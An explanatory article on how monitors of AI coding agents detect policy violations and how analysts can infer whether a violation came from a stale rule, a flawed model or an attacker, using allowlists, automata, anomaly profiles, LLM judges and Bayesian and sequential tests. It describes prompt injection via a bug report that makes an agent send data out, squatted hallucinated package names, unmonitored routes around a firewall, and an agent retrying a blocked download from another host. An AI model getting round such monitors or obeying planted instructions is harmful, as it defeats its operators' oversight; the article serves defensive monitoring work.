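# Policy violations by AI components as signs of malfunction or subversion

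## What is a policy violation by an AI component, and what might cause one?

A policy violation by an AI component is an action, attempted or completed, that the component's policy forbids. The policy is the set of rules about which actions, or sequences of actions, the component may take. A component is a part of a larger system whose actions an observer can follow separately from the rest. The components discussed here are usually trained models or agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line. A monitor is a mechanism outside the component that checks its actions against the policy. Some monitors only report what they find. A wrapper is a monitor that every action must pass through, so it can also block or change the action.

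Suppose a company lets a coding agent work on its software. The agent reads and edits the code, runs the tests and installs the packages (ready-made software libraries) the code needs. It may contact only hosts on the company's allowlist. If the agent runs a command that would connect to a host not on the list, a wrapper around the agent blocks the connection and logs the attempt.

GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for GitHub Copilot* describes a firewall around its coding agent, with a default allowlist of hosts such as package registries and certificate authorities. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning on the pull request (the page where people review a proposed change) shows the developer the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub says the firewall protects against both unexpected behaviour by the agent and malicious instructions to it. The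 warning may not reveal which of these caused the request, because the address and command could be the same in either case.

### Four explanations of one blocked request

The list of permitted hosts may be out of date, as happened to some of GitHub's customers in 2026. *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) explains that from February 27 the agent stopped using a single GitHub address and began to connect to one of three, depending on the user's subscription. On a network that still listed only the old address, tasks could fail because the agent could no longer reach GitHub. The change affected only teams that ran the agent on their own machines, or on larger GitHub machines with private Azure networking. For those teams, a burst of blocked requests would have meant that the agent was working as GitHub intended. GitHub then told them, in *Network configuration changes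 for Copilot coding agent now in effect* (2026), that they could remove the old host. A company that missed this second notice has a list that still permits a host the agent no longer needs.

Incomplete lists are probably normal. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers its coding agent Codex, tells customers that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error" and that OpenAI will keep revising its own preset list.

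The model may have invented the address. Language models produce plausible names for things that do not exist, and the closest well-measured case is package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five recent models on about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the packages they named against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to a package that did not exist when the model named it. Those rates do not transfer to host addresses, and the study did not test agents that can look a package up before naming it. A request for a non-existent package also normally goes to a public registry, which is on the allowlist, so the wrapper lets it through and the installation fails. The wrapper intervenes only when the host itself is invented, such as a private package server that the company has never had.

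Prompt injection may cause a violation. An attacker puts instructions into a web page, a document or a bug report, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the bug report includes instructions to run a script that sends the latest commit message to an outside server. The server is not on OpenAI's preset list of common development domains, so for an agent restricted to that list, the only result would be a blocked request.

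Or the agent may have been trying to get around an earlier refusal. It needed a library, the wrapper blocked the download, and the agent tried a copy on another host. Neither the operator nor an adversary told it to do that, so the attempt was an uninstructed action, though the agent was still working on its assigned task.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms that engineers who study dependable systems use for causes and symptoms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so an investigator has to infer it and cannot read it directly from a log.

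Faults, errors and failures occur in sequence. A fault can lie dormant for years. Once active, it produces an error, which spreads inside the component. If the error reaches the point where the component delivers its service, the component fails. That failure acts as a fault in the surrounding system, where the same sequence can begin again.

In the planted-text case, the bug report is an external fault. It can do harm only because the agent already has an internal fault, a tendency to obey instructions in material it was only supposed to read. Avižienis and colleagues call such an internal fault a vulnerability. The error is the agent's altered state, in which it treats running the attacker's script as part of its job. The failure is the request to the outside host. The wrapper blocks the connection, so the agent's failure does not become a failure of the company's system as a whole. The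 log records the agent's failure but not the error or the two faults that led to it.

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria and consider 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. The important criterion here is the objective of the people involved. A fault is malicious if someone introduces it to cause harm. All other faults are non-malicious, including both slips and some deliberate choices. For example, a designer may trade protection for speed, or an operator may depart from procedure to deal with an unforeseen situation without realising what damage could follow.

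That description of the operator fits the agent looking for a way around a refusal well, although the taxonomy's operators were people and other outside parties acting on the system. The taxonomy leaves open whether a model can make a "deliberate" decision in the same sense.

The out-of-date list also fits the scheme. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a partial specification of the system, and specifications can contain faults. When an activity violates the policy, either the system has failed or the policy does not adequately describe what its writers wanted. The policy may have been adequate when it was written and become outdated later, as it did when GitHub's address changed.

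### Sound, flawed and subverted components

A sound component works as intended, so an alarm about it comes from a bad rule or a mistake by the monitor. A flawed component misbehaves because of a defect in its design, training or configuration, with no adversary involved. A subverted component is one whose behaviour an adversary has altered or directed through its inputs, training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or surrounding software.

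The agent in the out-of-date list example is sound, the one that invented an address is flawed, and the one that obeyed the bug report is subverted. The agent that looked for another host is harder to classify. It isn't subverted, because no adversary was involved. It is flawed if its developers consider working around a refusal a training defect, but they may have deliberately trained it to keep going when a first attempt fails.

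Flaws and subversion also overlap. An outside attack usually needs a vulnerability, so a subverted component will usually have a flaw as well. The two cases differ in whether an adversary exploited the flaw. For example, *PackMonitor* (2026) describes attackers who collect the package names that popular models tend to invent and register malicious packages under them. The next agent to install such a package runs the attacker's code. Because the package would come from a listed registry, the agent would be subverted without violating the network policy. Such registrations do happen, though rarely so far. Of 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Registration alone does not prove an attack, since researchers and defenders reserve names too.

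*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. I would not use that figure as a base rate (how common a cause is before taking any alarm into account) for current agents, because the period ends before coding agents that read untrusted web pages came into wide use, and a successful attack may never reach the press.

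### Detection errors and diagnosis errors

People can be wrong about why an agent broke a rule even when a monitor correctly judged that it did. This is a diagnosis error, as distinct from a detection error, which is a wrong judgement about whether the agent broke the rule.

Under GitHub's matching rules, an allowlist entry for packages.contoso.corp (Contoso is a fictional company) also permits prod.packages.contoso.corp, but not artifacts.contoso.corp. A wrapper that blocked the "prod" address would be making a detection error. A wrapper that blocked the "artifacts" address would be correct, even if the company had meant to allow it and forgotten. In that case, an analyst who read the log and reported that an attacker had taken over the agent would be making a diagnosis error, even though the alarm was accurate.

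Blocking the forgotten address was correct under the list as written, but it was a false alarm given what the company intended. Here the written policy is the standard, and a bad rule counts as one possible cause of a violation. Anyone comparing published error rates needs to know which standard the researchers used, because the two can give quite different figures for the same log.

Researchers' own checks go wrong in the same ways. Earlier versions of Churilov's study compared package names with lists from 2025, so they counted packages published since then as invented. They also mistook correct import statements for wrong package names, because some Python packages have one name in the registry and another in code. Churilov had originally counted 1,394 mentions of invented packages by the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Rechecking showed that 189 of these were correct import statements and 51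 referred to packages that already existed, so the original check was wrong about roughly 17% of them.

A record of what an AI component did is seldom enough to diagnose why it did it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that traditional security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing or a program attempting a connection. To find out why, OpenAI's security team adds logs from the agent itself, including the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, and any approvals. A second AI agent analyses these logs so that human reviewers can distinguish expected behaviour, benign mistakes and activity that warrants escalation. These categories indicate how urgently someone should look, but they don't correspond exactly to whether the component is sound, flawed or subverted, since a serious flaw might warrant escalation as much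 as an attack would. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the sorting is right.

Detection errors are easier to count. Avižienis and colleagues note that a detection mechanism can fail by raising a false alarm or by not signalling a real failure. In an invented example, the company's agent makes 10,000 network requests in a month, and the policy forbids 100 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
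|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of permitted behaviour that the monitor flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). The false-negative rate is the share of forbidden behaviour that it fails to flag (10 out of 100, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (90 out of 189, or about 48%). A monitor that flags only one permitted request in a hundred can still be wrong in more than half of its alarms, because permitted requests are so much more common than forbidden ones.

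These figures don't show what caused the violations. The table would be the same whether all 90 correct alarms came from invented addresses or from a single attacker.

### The reference monitor

An alarm's value as evidence depends on how the monitor is built, and computer security has had a standard for building monitors since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who could write programs. Most computers at the time checked which parts of memory a user's program could access but suspended the check for the operating system, so an attacker's best approach was to trick the operating system into fetching the data. Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which checks every access that any program attempts, including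 the operating system, against what the program's user is allowed to do.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this work:

- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can vouch for a check that someone else can alter.
- It must always be invoked, for every program.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, exhaustively if necessary. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, which Anderson thought made them practically impossible to validate.

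Current wrappers for coding agents meet these requirements unevenly. GitHub says its firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. The firewall doesn't cover setup steps or servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. GitHub also says sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. OpenAI says in its Codex documentation that its network rules cover more, including scripts, programs and subprocesses started by the agent's commands.

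Gaps in monitoring distort the evidence. An attacker who knows about an unmonitored route will use it, whereas a model that has invented an address sends its request by whatever route the command happens to use. The log will therefore tend to overstate the share of violations caused by flaws rather than attacks, and an empty log is weak evidence that no violation occurred. A logged violation may also be one step in a longer sequence, and the step that would have explained it may have taken the unmonitored route.

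If the component, or whoever has subverted it, can tamper with the monitor, the log entries may be unreliable. An intruder could delete entries or write false ones that implicate another component.

Newer designs have the most trouble meeting the requirement that the mechanism be small and testable. A programmer can check the few lines of code needed to compare an address with a list. But OpenAI also uses a mode in which a second AI agent decides whether to approve certain actions that would cross the first agent's boundary. Nobody can test a language model exhaustively in Anderson's sense, so any refusal could be due to a mistake by the reviewing model or a problem with the agent under review.

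Even a monitor that met all three requirements would enforce only the policy it was given. Anderson deliberately called the mechanism a device for containing programs, which is only part of security. For example, OpenAI's preset allowlist includes github.com, where anyone can open an account. If a planted instruction told the agent to send the company's code there, and the agent could do so, the monitor would raise no alarm because the host is on the list.

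## How does a monitor decide that an action is out of policy?

Monitors use four main methods to decide whether an action is out of policy: explicit rules, learned profiles of normal behaviour, limits on physical quantities, and a language model acting as judge. A list of permitted hosts is not enough to catch an agent that sends the company's code to a stranger's account on github.com. The monitor might also need information about what the agent had read beforehand, how it normally behaves, or what the user had asked it to do.

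### Explicit rules

Most of the defences that developers ship with tool-using agents are rule-based, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). An allowlist is the simplest kind of rule because the monitor can check each action separately. Other rules depend on the order of actions. If a company forbids its coding agent to make any outside connection after reading a secret, such as a file of passwords, the monitor has to keep track of whether the agent has read one.

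It can keep track with an automaton, a device that is always in one of a set of states and changes state when certain events occur. This rule needs three states:

```
               reads a secret            connects outside
 [NO SECRET] ------------------> [SECRET] ------------------> [VIOLATION]
```

An outside connection changes nothing while the automaton is in the "no secret" state. Other actions, such as running the tests, never change the state, and no event leads out of "violation".

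| Step | Permitted trace | State afterwards | Forbidden trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connects to the package registry | No secret | Reads the password file | Secret |
| 2 | Reads the password file | Secret | Runs the tests | Secret |
| 3 | Runs the tests | Secret | Connects to the package registry | Violation |

Both traces contain the same three actions, so a monitor that checked actions one at a time would treat them alike. In the forbidden trace, the agent may have opened the connection only to install a library, and the automaton does not track whether the connection carried any passwords.

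Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proposed writing security policies as automata of this kind. His example forbids a program to send messages after reading a file. The automaton needs only two states, because the monitor halts the program as soon as the automaton has no permitted move. Schneider warned that the rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. For a coding agent, sending would include pushing to a repository, publishing a package and looking up a domain name, since the name can carry data.

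### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Schneider also worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has three limits:

- It sees only the execution in front of it, so it cannot compare that execution with others that might have happened.
- It cannot see the future, so it cannot let a forbidden partial execution continue in the hope that a later step will put things right.
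- If it is going to reject an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that fit within these limits are safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. Write Γ for the set of permitted executions, σ for an execution, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

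Every forbidden execution reaches a point after which nothing the program does could make the execution acceptable. The forbidden trace above reaches that point at step 3.

If a rule says the agent must eventually delete its temporary copy of the customer data, there is no point at which the agent has definitely broken it. However long the agent has waited, it might still delete the copy at the next step. If the company instead set a deadline of 50 steps, a monitor could enforce it by halting the agent in time. A deadline of ten minutes is also a safety property, but Schneider pointed out that a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. So this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Later researchers proved that a monitor that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

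A monitor also cannot detect information leaks directly, because a message reveals something about a password only if the message would have been different had the password been different, and the monitor cannot observe executions that never took place. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as allowing no connections after the agent reads a secret. Such a rule also blocks harmless actions, so many of its alarms will be correct under the written policy even though the agent was neither malfunctioning nor subverted and no secret was about to leak.

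### The intercept, evaluate and commit cycle

Current monitors for agents usually refuse the action and let the agent carry on. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the cycle:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the monitor holds it.
2. The monitor works out what state the system would be in if the call went ahead.
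3. It checks that state against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the state, the monitor runs the tool and records the new state. Otherwise it discards the new state and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

When the agent proposes a connection after reading the password file, the projected state is "violation", so the monitor refuses the connection and the recorded state remains "secret". The agent can keep working offline.

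What the monitor records after a refusal affects how many alarms it raises. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes an attempt from a completed effect. If the monitor moves to "violation" on the attempt and stays there, it will reject everything the agent does next, including harmless edits. The log could then contain 200 alarms that all stem from one request. Ferrando instead proposes a gate that checks each new request against the effects that were completed, and a separate audit record that keeps the refused attempt. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would be a mistake, because it would also erase the record that the agent had read a secret.

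Ferrando proves that such a gate prevents every forbidden effect under several conditions, including that it handles actions one at a time. Otherwise, if an agent asks to read a secret and to connect outside at the same moment, the monitor could approve both because it checks each request against the state before either action took place.

### When the monitor is unsure what it saw

The automaton needs a yes or no answer to the question "did the agent read a secret?". The file name may be enough to tell, but often a classifier has to estimate a probability from the content. The obvious solution is to pick a cut-off such as 0.5 and treat anything below it as harmless.

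Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example of how comparing each probability with a cut-off separately can fail. An agent is about to call an outside service with text based on two earlier messages, and the policy forbids the call if either message refers to a certain company. The classifier gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 that the messages refer to it. Both are below the cut-off, so the monitor allows the call. But the chance that at least one message refers to the company is about 0.59 (1 − 0.55 × 0.75) if the two are independent. It could be as high as 0.70 if the messages never both refer to it, or as low as 0.45 if the second does so only when the first does.

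The relationship between such probabilities is usually unknown, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the highest overall risk consistent with them. Their monitor blocks the action if that worst case exceeds a limit. The monitor also tracks the probabilities through a chain of tool calls. In one example, an agent redacts a file that has a 0.9 chance of being sensitive, using a tool that fails with probability 0.1. The agent then adds a second file with a 0.2 chance of being sensitive and sends the result to an outside company. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018, or 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive content and the two risks never coincide, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. A company that blocks transfers at 30% or above would stop this one only if it used the worst-case figure.

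The exact calculation becomes unmanageable as facts accumulate, because each new fact doubles the number of cases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a faster approximation that may overstate the worst case but never understates it. Their tests on agent traces used randomly generated classifier probabilities and treated the exact worst case as the correct answer. The tests therefore show that the approximation is close to the exact result, but give little evidence of how many real leaks the monitor would catch. On long runs that merge many files, the approximation can climb towards 100%, at which point the monitor would refuse every transfer.

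The method also assumes that an attacker cannot change how often the classifier fails. That assumption is least reliable where a monitor matters most, because an attacker who plants a document can also choose wording that the classifier will misclassify. An alarm from this monitor means that the risk may have exceeded the limit, so it is weaker evidence of a violation than a blocked connection to an unlisted host.

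### Temporal logic and combined monitors

An automaton for dozens of rules is hard to draw and read. Temporal logic lets people write the same rules as formulas, with symbols for "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". The rule about secrets becomes □(secret → □¬connect), which means it is always true that if the agent reads a secret, it never connects afterwards.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies this to language models with a system named TRAC. At each step a labeller, which may itself be a language model, decides which basic statements are true, such as "the agent read a secret". The monitor then rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. After the agent reads a secret, the remaining formula includes □¬connect. If the agent then connects, the formula becomes false and the monitor reports a violation. Each rule has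 its own formula, so the report can identify the broken rule and the steps that led to the violation. This gives an investigator more information than a bare refusal would.

TRAC gives one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or neither so far. One rule that Alamdari and colleagues discuss requires a company to pay every valid invoice eventually. An unpaid invoice stays at "neither so far" however old it gets, as one would expect from Schneider's result. Alamdari and colleagues also prove that the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are always correct, provided the labeller never makes mistakes. Real labellers do make mistakes, so a reported violation may come from a mislabelled file.

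Basic temporal logic also cannot count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that this logic cannot express a limit on a monitor's false-positive rate over a rolling window. Such a limit requires a richer language that handles numbers.

Since no single notation suits every rule, Ferrando built a system that runs different kinds of monitor side by side. In his main experiment, a simulated agent responds to a computer security incident. A temporal monitor requires a recent approval and a recent backup before the agent changes anything. A second monitor, an ordinary program, checks where the agent sends its report and whether the text contains a secret key. Across seven scripted runs with 34 actions, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe actions through. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe actions. Ferrando wrote the runs and no language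 model chose the actions, so the experiment shows that the monitors complement each other but doesn't provide an error rate for real agents.

A second experiment varied the information available to the temporal monitor. The rule allowed the agent to report on an incident only after someone had approved that incident. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the monitor's input, an approval for one incident let the agent report on another. When he hid the approvals, which travelled through a different channel, the monitor blocked both of the legitimate reports in the test. In each case the rule was right and the monitor applied it properly, but to incomplete information. If two histories give a monitor the same input but the rule treats them differently, no monitor with that input can judge both correctly.

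### Learned profiles of normal behaviour

Explicit rules catch only actions that someone thought to forbid. A monitor can instead learn a profile of what a component usually does and flag any action that does not fit it.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built profiles from system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, read it and so on. They ran a program normally and noted, for each call, which calls came one, two or three places later. Their worked example starts from this sequence:

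open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here "read" immediately follows "open" in one place and "getrlimit" does in another, so the profile accepts both. Suppose a new run is identical except that the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". Four pairs in the new run are missing from the profile, including "open" directly after another "open". A sequence of L calls, checked k places ahead, contains k(L − (k+1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3, there are 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

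Forrest and colleagues then profiled sendmail, a widely used mail program. They sent it 112 specially constructed messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the profile. They compared this profile with traces of attacks and of one ordinary fault. They also profiled lpr, a printing program, and tested one attack on it. With a window of six calls, they found these mismatch rates:

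| What happened | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Attack using a special sendmail command-line option | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflowed sendmail's memory through the logging system (four runs) | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack using an old mail alias that decodes files | 0.3% |
| Attack on lpr, against its own profile | 1.4% |
| Two attacks on sendmail that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail-forwarding loop, with no attacker | 1.8% |

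The attacks left traces, which was new and useful when most such systems profiled users rather than programs. But the forwarding loop, a configuration mistake, scored higher than three of the seven successful attack traces. Forrest and colleagues reported that the loop deviated less than all the intrusions except the alias and printer attacks, but their figures show that one of the four overflow runs also scored below the loop. A higher score therefore did not indicate whether the cause was a flaw or an attacker.

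The study gives no false-positive rate for everyday use. Forrest and colleagues kept adding normal behaviour to the profile until it produced no mismatches, and they had not yet tried the method on a working mail server. They expected it to miss some attacks. An intruder who logs in with a stolen account may cause the program to make only its usual calls. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) found that recording pairs of calls gave significantly fewer false positives than the full sequences most later researchers had used, but it may also make normal behaviour easier for attackers to imitate.

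Forrest and colleagues thought the method would work because a program's code rarely changes, so its system calls occur at fixed places. An AI agent writes new commands for every task, so unfamiliar behaviour may only mean that the task is unfamiliar. The first detector in *Trajectory Guard* (2026) averaged all the steps of a run and looked for outliers, but averaging hid single bad steps. Comparing the steps with the user's task worked better, though the detector still ignored the order of the steps and performed poorly on runs recorded in a different format.

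Other detectors need information that an operator may not have. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes one that requires labelled templates for each scenario and another that reads the model's internal attention weights, which a company renting a model from a provider normally cannot see.

Anomalies are often mundane. *TrajAD* (2026) lists made-up tool parameters, endless loops and redundant steps among the common ones. An agent that runs the same test forty times is behaving abnormally but may not have broken any rule.

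### Limits on physical state

When a component controls machinery, a monitor can check the results of its commands instead of the commands themselves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes signal temporal logic, in which a rule can require a condition on continuous measurements to hold "always" or "eventually" within a set period. The logic also gives a number for the margin by which the system satisfied each rule.

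Suppose a model controls the heater in a tank, and the policy says the temperature must always stay below 80 °C. The number is then the limit minus the highest reading. Readings of 70, 76 and 79 give +1, so the system complied by one degree. Readings of 70, 83 and 78 give −3, which is a violation. An operator can set an alarm to go off when the margin gets small, before any violation occurs.

This method catches dangerous results whatever route the command took, including routes that no other monitor covers. It misses harm that leaves the measurements unchanged, such as data theft, and it will give wrong results if a sensor is broken or falsified. Schneider's point about the clock applies here too, because halting the model does not stop the tank from heating. The monitor therefore has to act while there is still time for the tank to cool, for example by switching to a simpler controller.

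### A language model as judge

Some rules are hard to check with any of these methods. For example, a company may want its customer-service agent to greet people warmly, which a list of permitted actions can't specify. The operator can instead give a language model the agent's log and the policy in plain language, sometimes with examples of compliance and violation, and ask whether the agent complied. The model can also compare the agent's actions with the user's request. If a user asked for a bug fix and the agent copied the code to a stranger's account, the model might notice that the user wouldn't have wanted that.

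Language-model judges are less reliable at checking whether steps happened in the required order. Alamdari and colleagues had simulated agents deliver packages, cook meals and do school science experiments under rules about the order of steps. Language models then read the logs and looked for violations. Small models that only labelled events, leaving TRAC to check the order, did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, so their main difficulty seems to have been keeping track of the sequence.

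In another test with artificial logs, Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether event B ever followed event A, and varied the distance between the events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their answers became nearly random. The strongest models answered this simple question well, but they also got worse with distance when the rule was more complicated. Adding more rules worsened performance too.

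These results probably understate what a judge could do now. At least one of the large judges in the simulations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025, and the models had no tools in the tests with artificial logs. A judge that could write a short program to search the log would have avoided much of the problem. The simulations also treated the output of TRAC with perfect labels as the correct answer. That works for rules that temporal logic can express, but it leaves out the vague rules, where people most need a judge.

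A more persistent weakness is that the judge reads text an attacker may have written. An instruction planted in a bug report can end up in the log and may influence the judge as it influenced the agent. A language model that only labels events for TRAC is exposed to the same risk, though its task is narrower.

### What an alarm means under each method

When a monitor reports that an agent broke an explicit rule, an analyst can apply the same rule to the same log and get the same result. If the labels are right, the agent did what the rule forbids, or at least attempted it. The rule itself may still be wrong. For example, GitHub's change of address in February 2026 would have triggered alarms under any out-of-date address list, and those alarms would have applied the rule correctly.

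An anomaly establishes much less, only that the behaviour was missing from the recordings, which may have been too few or too old. The same change of address would have been anomalous against a profile built in January, even on a network that permitted both addresses. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) accordingly treats finding anomalies and diagnosing failures as separate tasks. An anomaly counts as a violation only if someone finds a rule that the agent broke.

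| Method | What an alarm means | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | The agent did or attempted something the rule forbids | The rule is outdated or too strict | Harm that no rule covers |
| Learned profile | The behaviour differs from what the monitor recorded earlier | A new task or a software update | An attack made up of familiar actions |
| Physical limit | A measurement crossed or approached its limit | A faulty sensor | Harm with no physical effect |
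| Language-model judge | The judge read the log as breaking the policy | A misread rule or event | A violation spread over many steps |

An anomaly can be more useful to an investigator than a broken rule. If a company's agent has never pushed code to an outside account, the company would want to know the first time it does, even though its policy allows access to github.com. An alert from a model acting as a judge is harder to interpret, because the same model may give a different verdict when it reads the same log again. If it does, the analyst learns that the judge is inconsistent but still has to find out what the agent did.

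## How much does a violation tell about its cause?

A single violation is usually weak evidence of its cause. It makes a flaw or an attack more probable, but how probable depends, by Bayes' rule, on how common each is and how often each would trigger the monitor.

### Bayes' rule for three explanations

The rule needs explanations that don't overlap, so an agent whose flaw an adversary has exploited counts only as subverted. With "|" standing for "given", the probability of subversion after an alarm is:

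P(subverted | alarm) = P(subverted) × P(alarm | subverted) / P(alarm)

P(subverted) is the base rate. P(alarm) is the overall chance of an alarm, which adds up the same product for all three explanations:

P(alarm) = P(sound) × P(alarm | sound) + P(flawed) × P(alarm | flawed) + P(subverted) × P(alarm | subverted)

The next table uses invented figures for a million coding agents, each behind a wrapper that checks its connections against an allowlist. A session is one run of an agent on one task. A sound agent occasionally sets off an alarm because the allowlist is out of date. A flawed agent sets one off whenever a task triggers its defect. A subverted agent sets one off in most sessions, but sometimes the attacker uses a permitted host, which raises no alarm.

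| Agent | Base rate | Number of agents | Chance of an alarm per session | Agents with an alarm in one session | Share of those agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 98.99% | 989,900 | 0.5% | about 4,950 | 70.6% |
| Flawed | 1% | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 28.5% |
| Subverted | 0.01% | 100 | 60% | 60 | 0.9% |

About 7,010 agents set off an alarm, and only 60 of them are subverted. An alarm makes subversion about 86 times more likely, but still unlikely. An analyst who treated every alarm as an attack would be wrong more than 99% of the time, but dismissing every alarm would miss a real defect or attack in about 29% of cases.

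The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an alarm under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. An alarm is 40 times as likely from a flawed agent as from a sound one (20% against 0.5%), and 120 times as likely from a subverted agent as from a sound one. But it is only 3 times as likely from a subverted agent as from a flawed one. Even if the monitor improved until every subverted agent set off an alarm in every session, that last ratio would rise only to 5 to 1, because flawed agents would still set off alarms in 20% of their sessions.

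### Further alarms

Suppose the same agent also sets off an alarm in its second session. If the two alarms are independent given the kind of agent, meaning that for an agent of a known kind the first alarm doesn't change the probability of the second, then their likelihood ratios multiply.

| Alarms in a row | Sound | Flawed | Subverted | Likelihood ratio, subverted to flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
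| 0 | 98.99% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1 | 70.6% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 86.8% | 7.8% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 78.6% | 21.2% | 27 |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 55.2% | 44.8% | 81 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 29.2% | 70.8% | 243 |

Two alarms are nearly enough to rule out a sound agent, so the analyst can be fairly confident that the agent needs attention. At that point, a flaw is still more likely than subversion. Telling the two apart takes many more alarms, because flawed agents start out 100 times as common as subverted ones and each alarm cuts that ratio only by a factor of three.

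### Wald's sequential test

An analyst watching an agent has to decide when to stop watching. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test for choosing between two explanations while the observations are still coming in. For a flaw and subversion, it works like this:

1. The analyst chooses two acceptable error rates. One, α, is the chance of declaring subversion when the agent is only flawed. The other, β, is the chance of declaring a flaw when the agent is subverted.
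2. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. After each session, the analyst multiplies it by the probability of what happened if the agent is subverted, divided by the probability if it is flawed.
3. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, the analyst declares subversion. If it falls to β/(1 − α), the analyst declares a flaw. Anywhere in between, the analyst waits for another session.

With both error rates at 1%, the upper line is 99 and the lower line is 1/99. Four alarms in a row bring the ratio to 81, and a fifth brings it to 243, which is above the upper line, the one for subversion.

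In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Jung, Paxson and colleagues used the test to catch port scanners, outsiders who try one address after another in search of a vulnerable machine. Scanners don't know which machines exist, so most of their attempts fail. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of a scanner's attempts fail, compared with 20% of a legitimate visitor's. Each failure then multiplies the ratio by four, so four failures in a row bring it to 256, past the line of 99. In recorded traffic from two research laboratories, the test typically identified scanners after four or five attempts. Jung and colleagues also showed that with Wald's simple formulas for the lines, the actual false-positive rate can be slightly higher than the chosen one, such as 1.01% instead of 1%.

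Five alarms are enough to cross the line, but in the table above they make subversion only about 71% probable, not 99%. The 1% error rate is the chance that the test wrongly declares a flawed agent subverted, and it doesn't account for how many flawed agents there are. In the example, the test might wrongly declare up to about 100 of the 10,000 flawed agents subverted, and it would correctly identify about 99 of the 100 subverted agents. Up to half of the agents it declares subverted could therefore be merely flawed.

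A company that wanted to be 99% sure before accusing anyone would have to account for base rates when setting its threshold. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, it would need a likelihood ratio of 9,900, or nine alarms in a row.

### Sessions without an alarm

Sessions without an alarm, or quiet sessions, are also evidence. In the example, 40% of a subverted agent's sessions are quiet, compared with 80% of a flawed agent's, so each quiet session halves the ratio. Seven in a row bring it to 1/128, which is below the lower line, and Wald's test would classify the agent as flawed. Most agents have both quiet sessions and sessions with alarms. By Wald's approximation, the test would take an average of about 12 sessions to reach a decision about a subverted agent and about 13 for a flawed one.

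An analyst who counts only the alarms can badly misjudge an agent. Suppose an agent sets off one alarm in ten sessions. Bayes' rule then gives a 94.6% chance that it is sound and a 5.4% chance that it is flawed. The chance that it is subverted is about 3 in a million, which is lower than before monitoring began.

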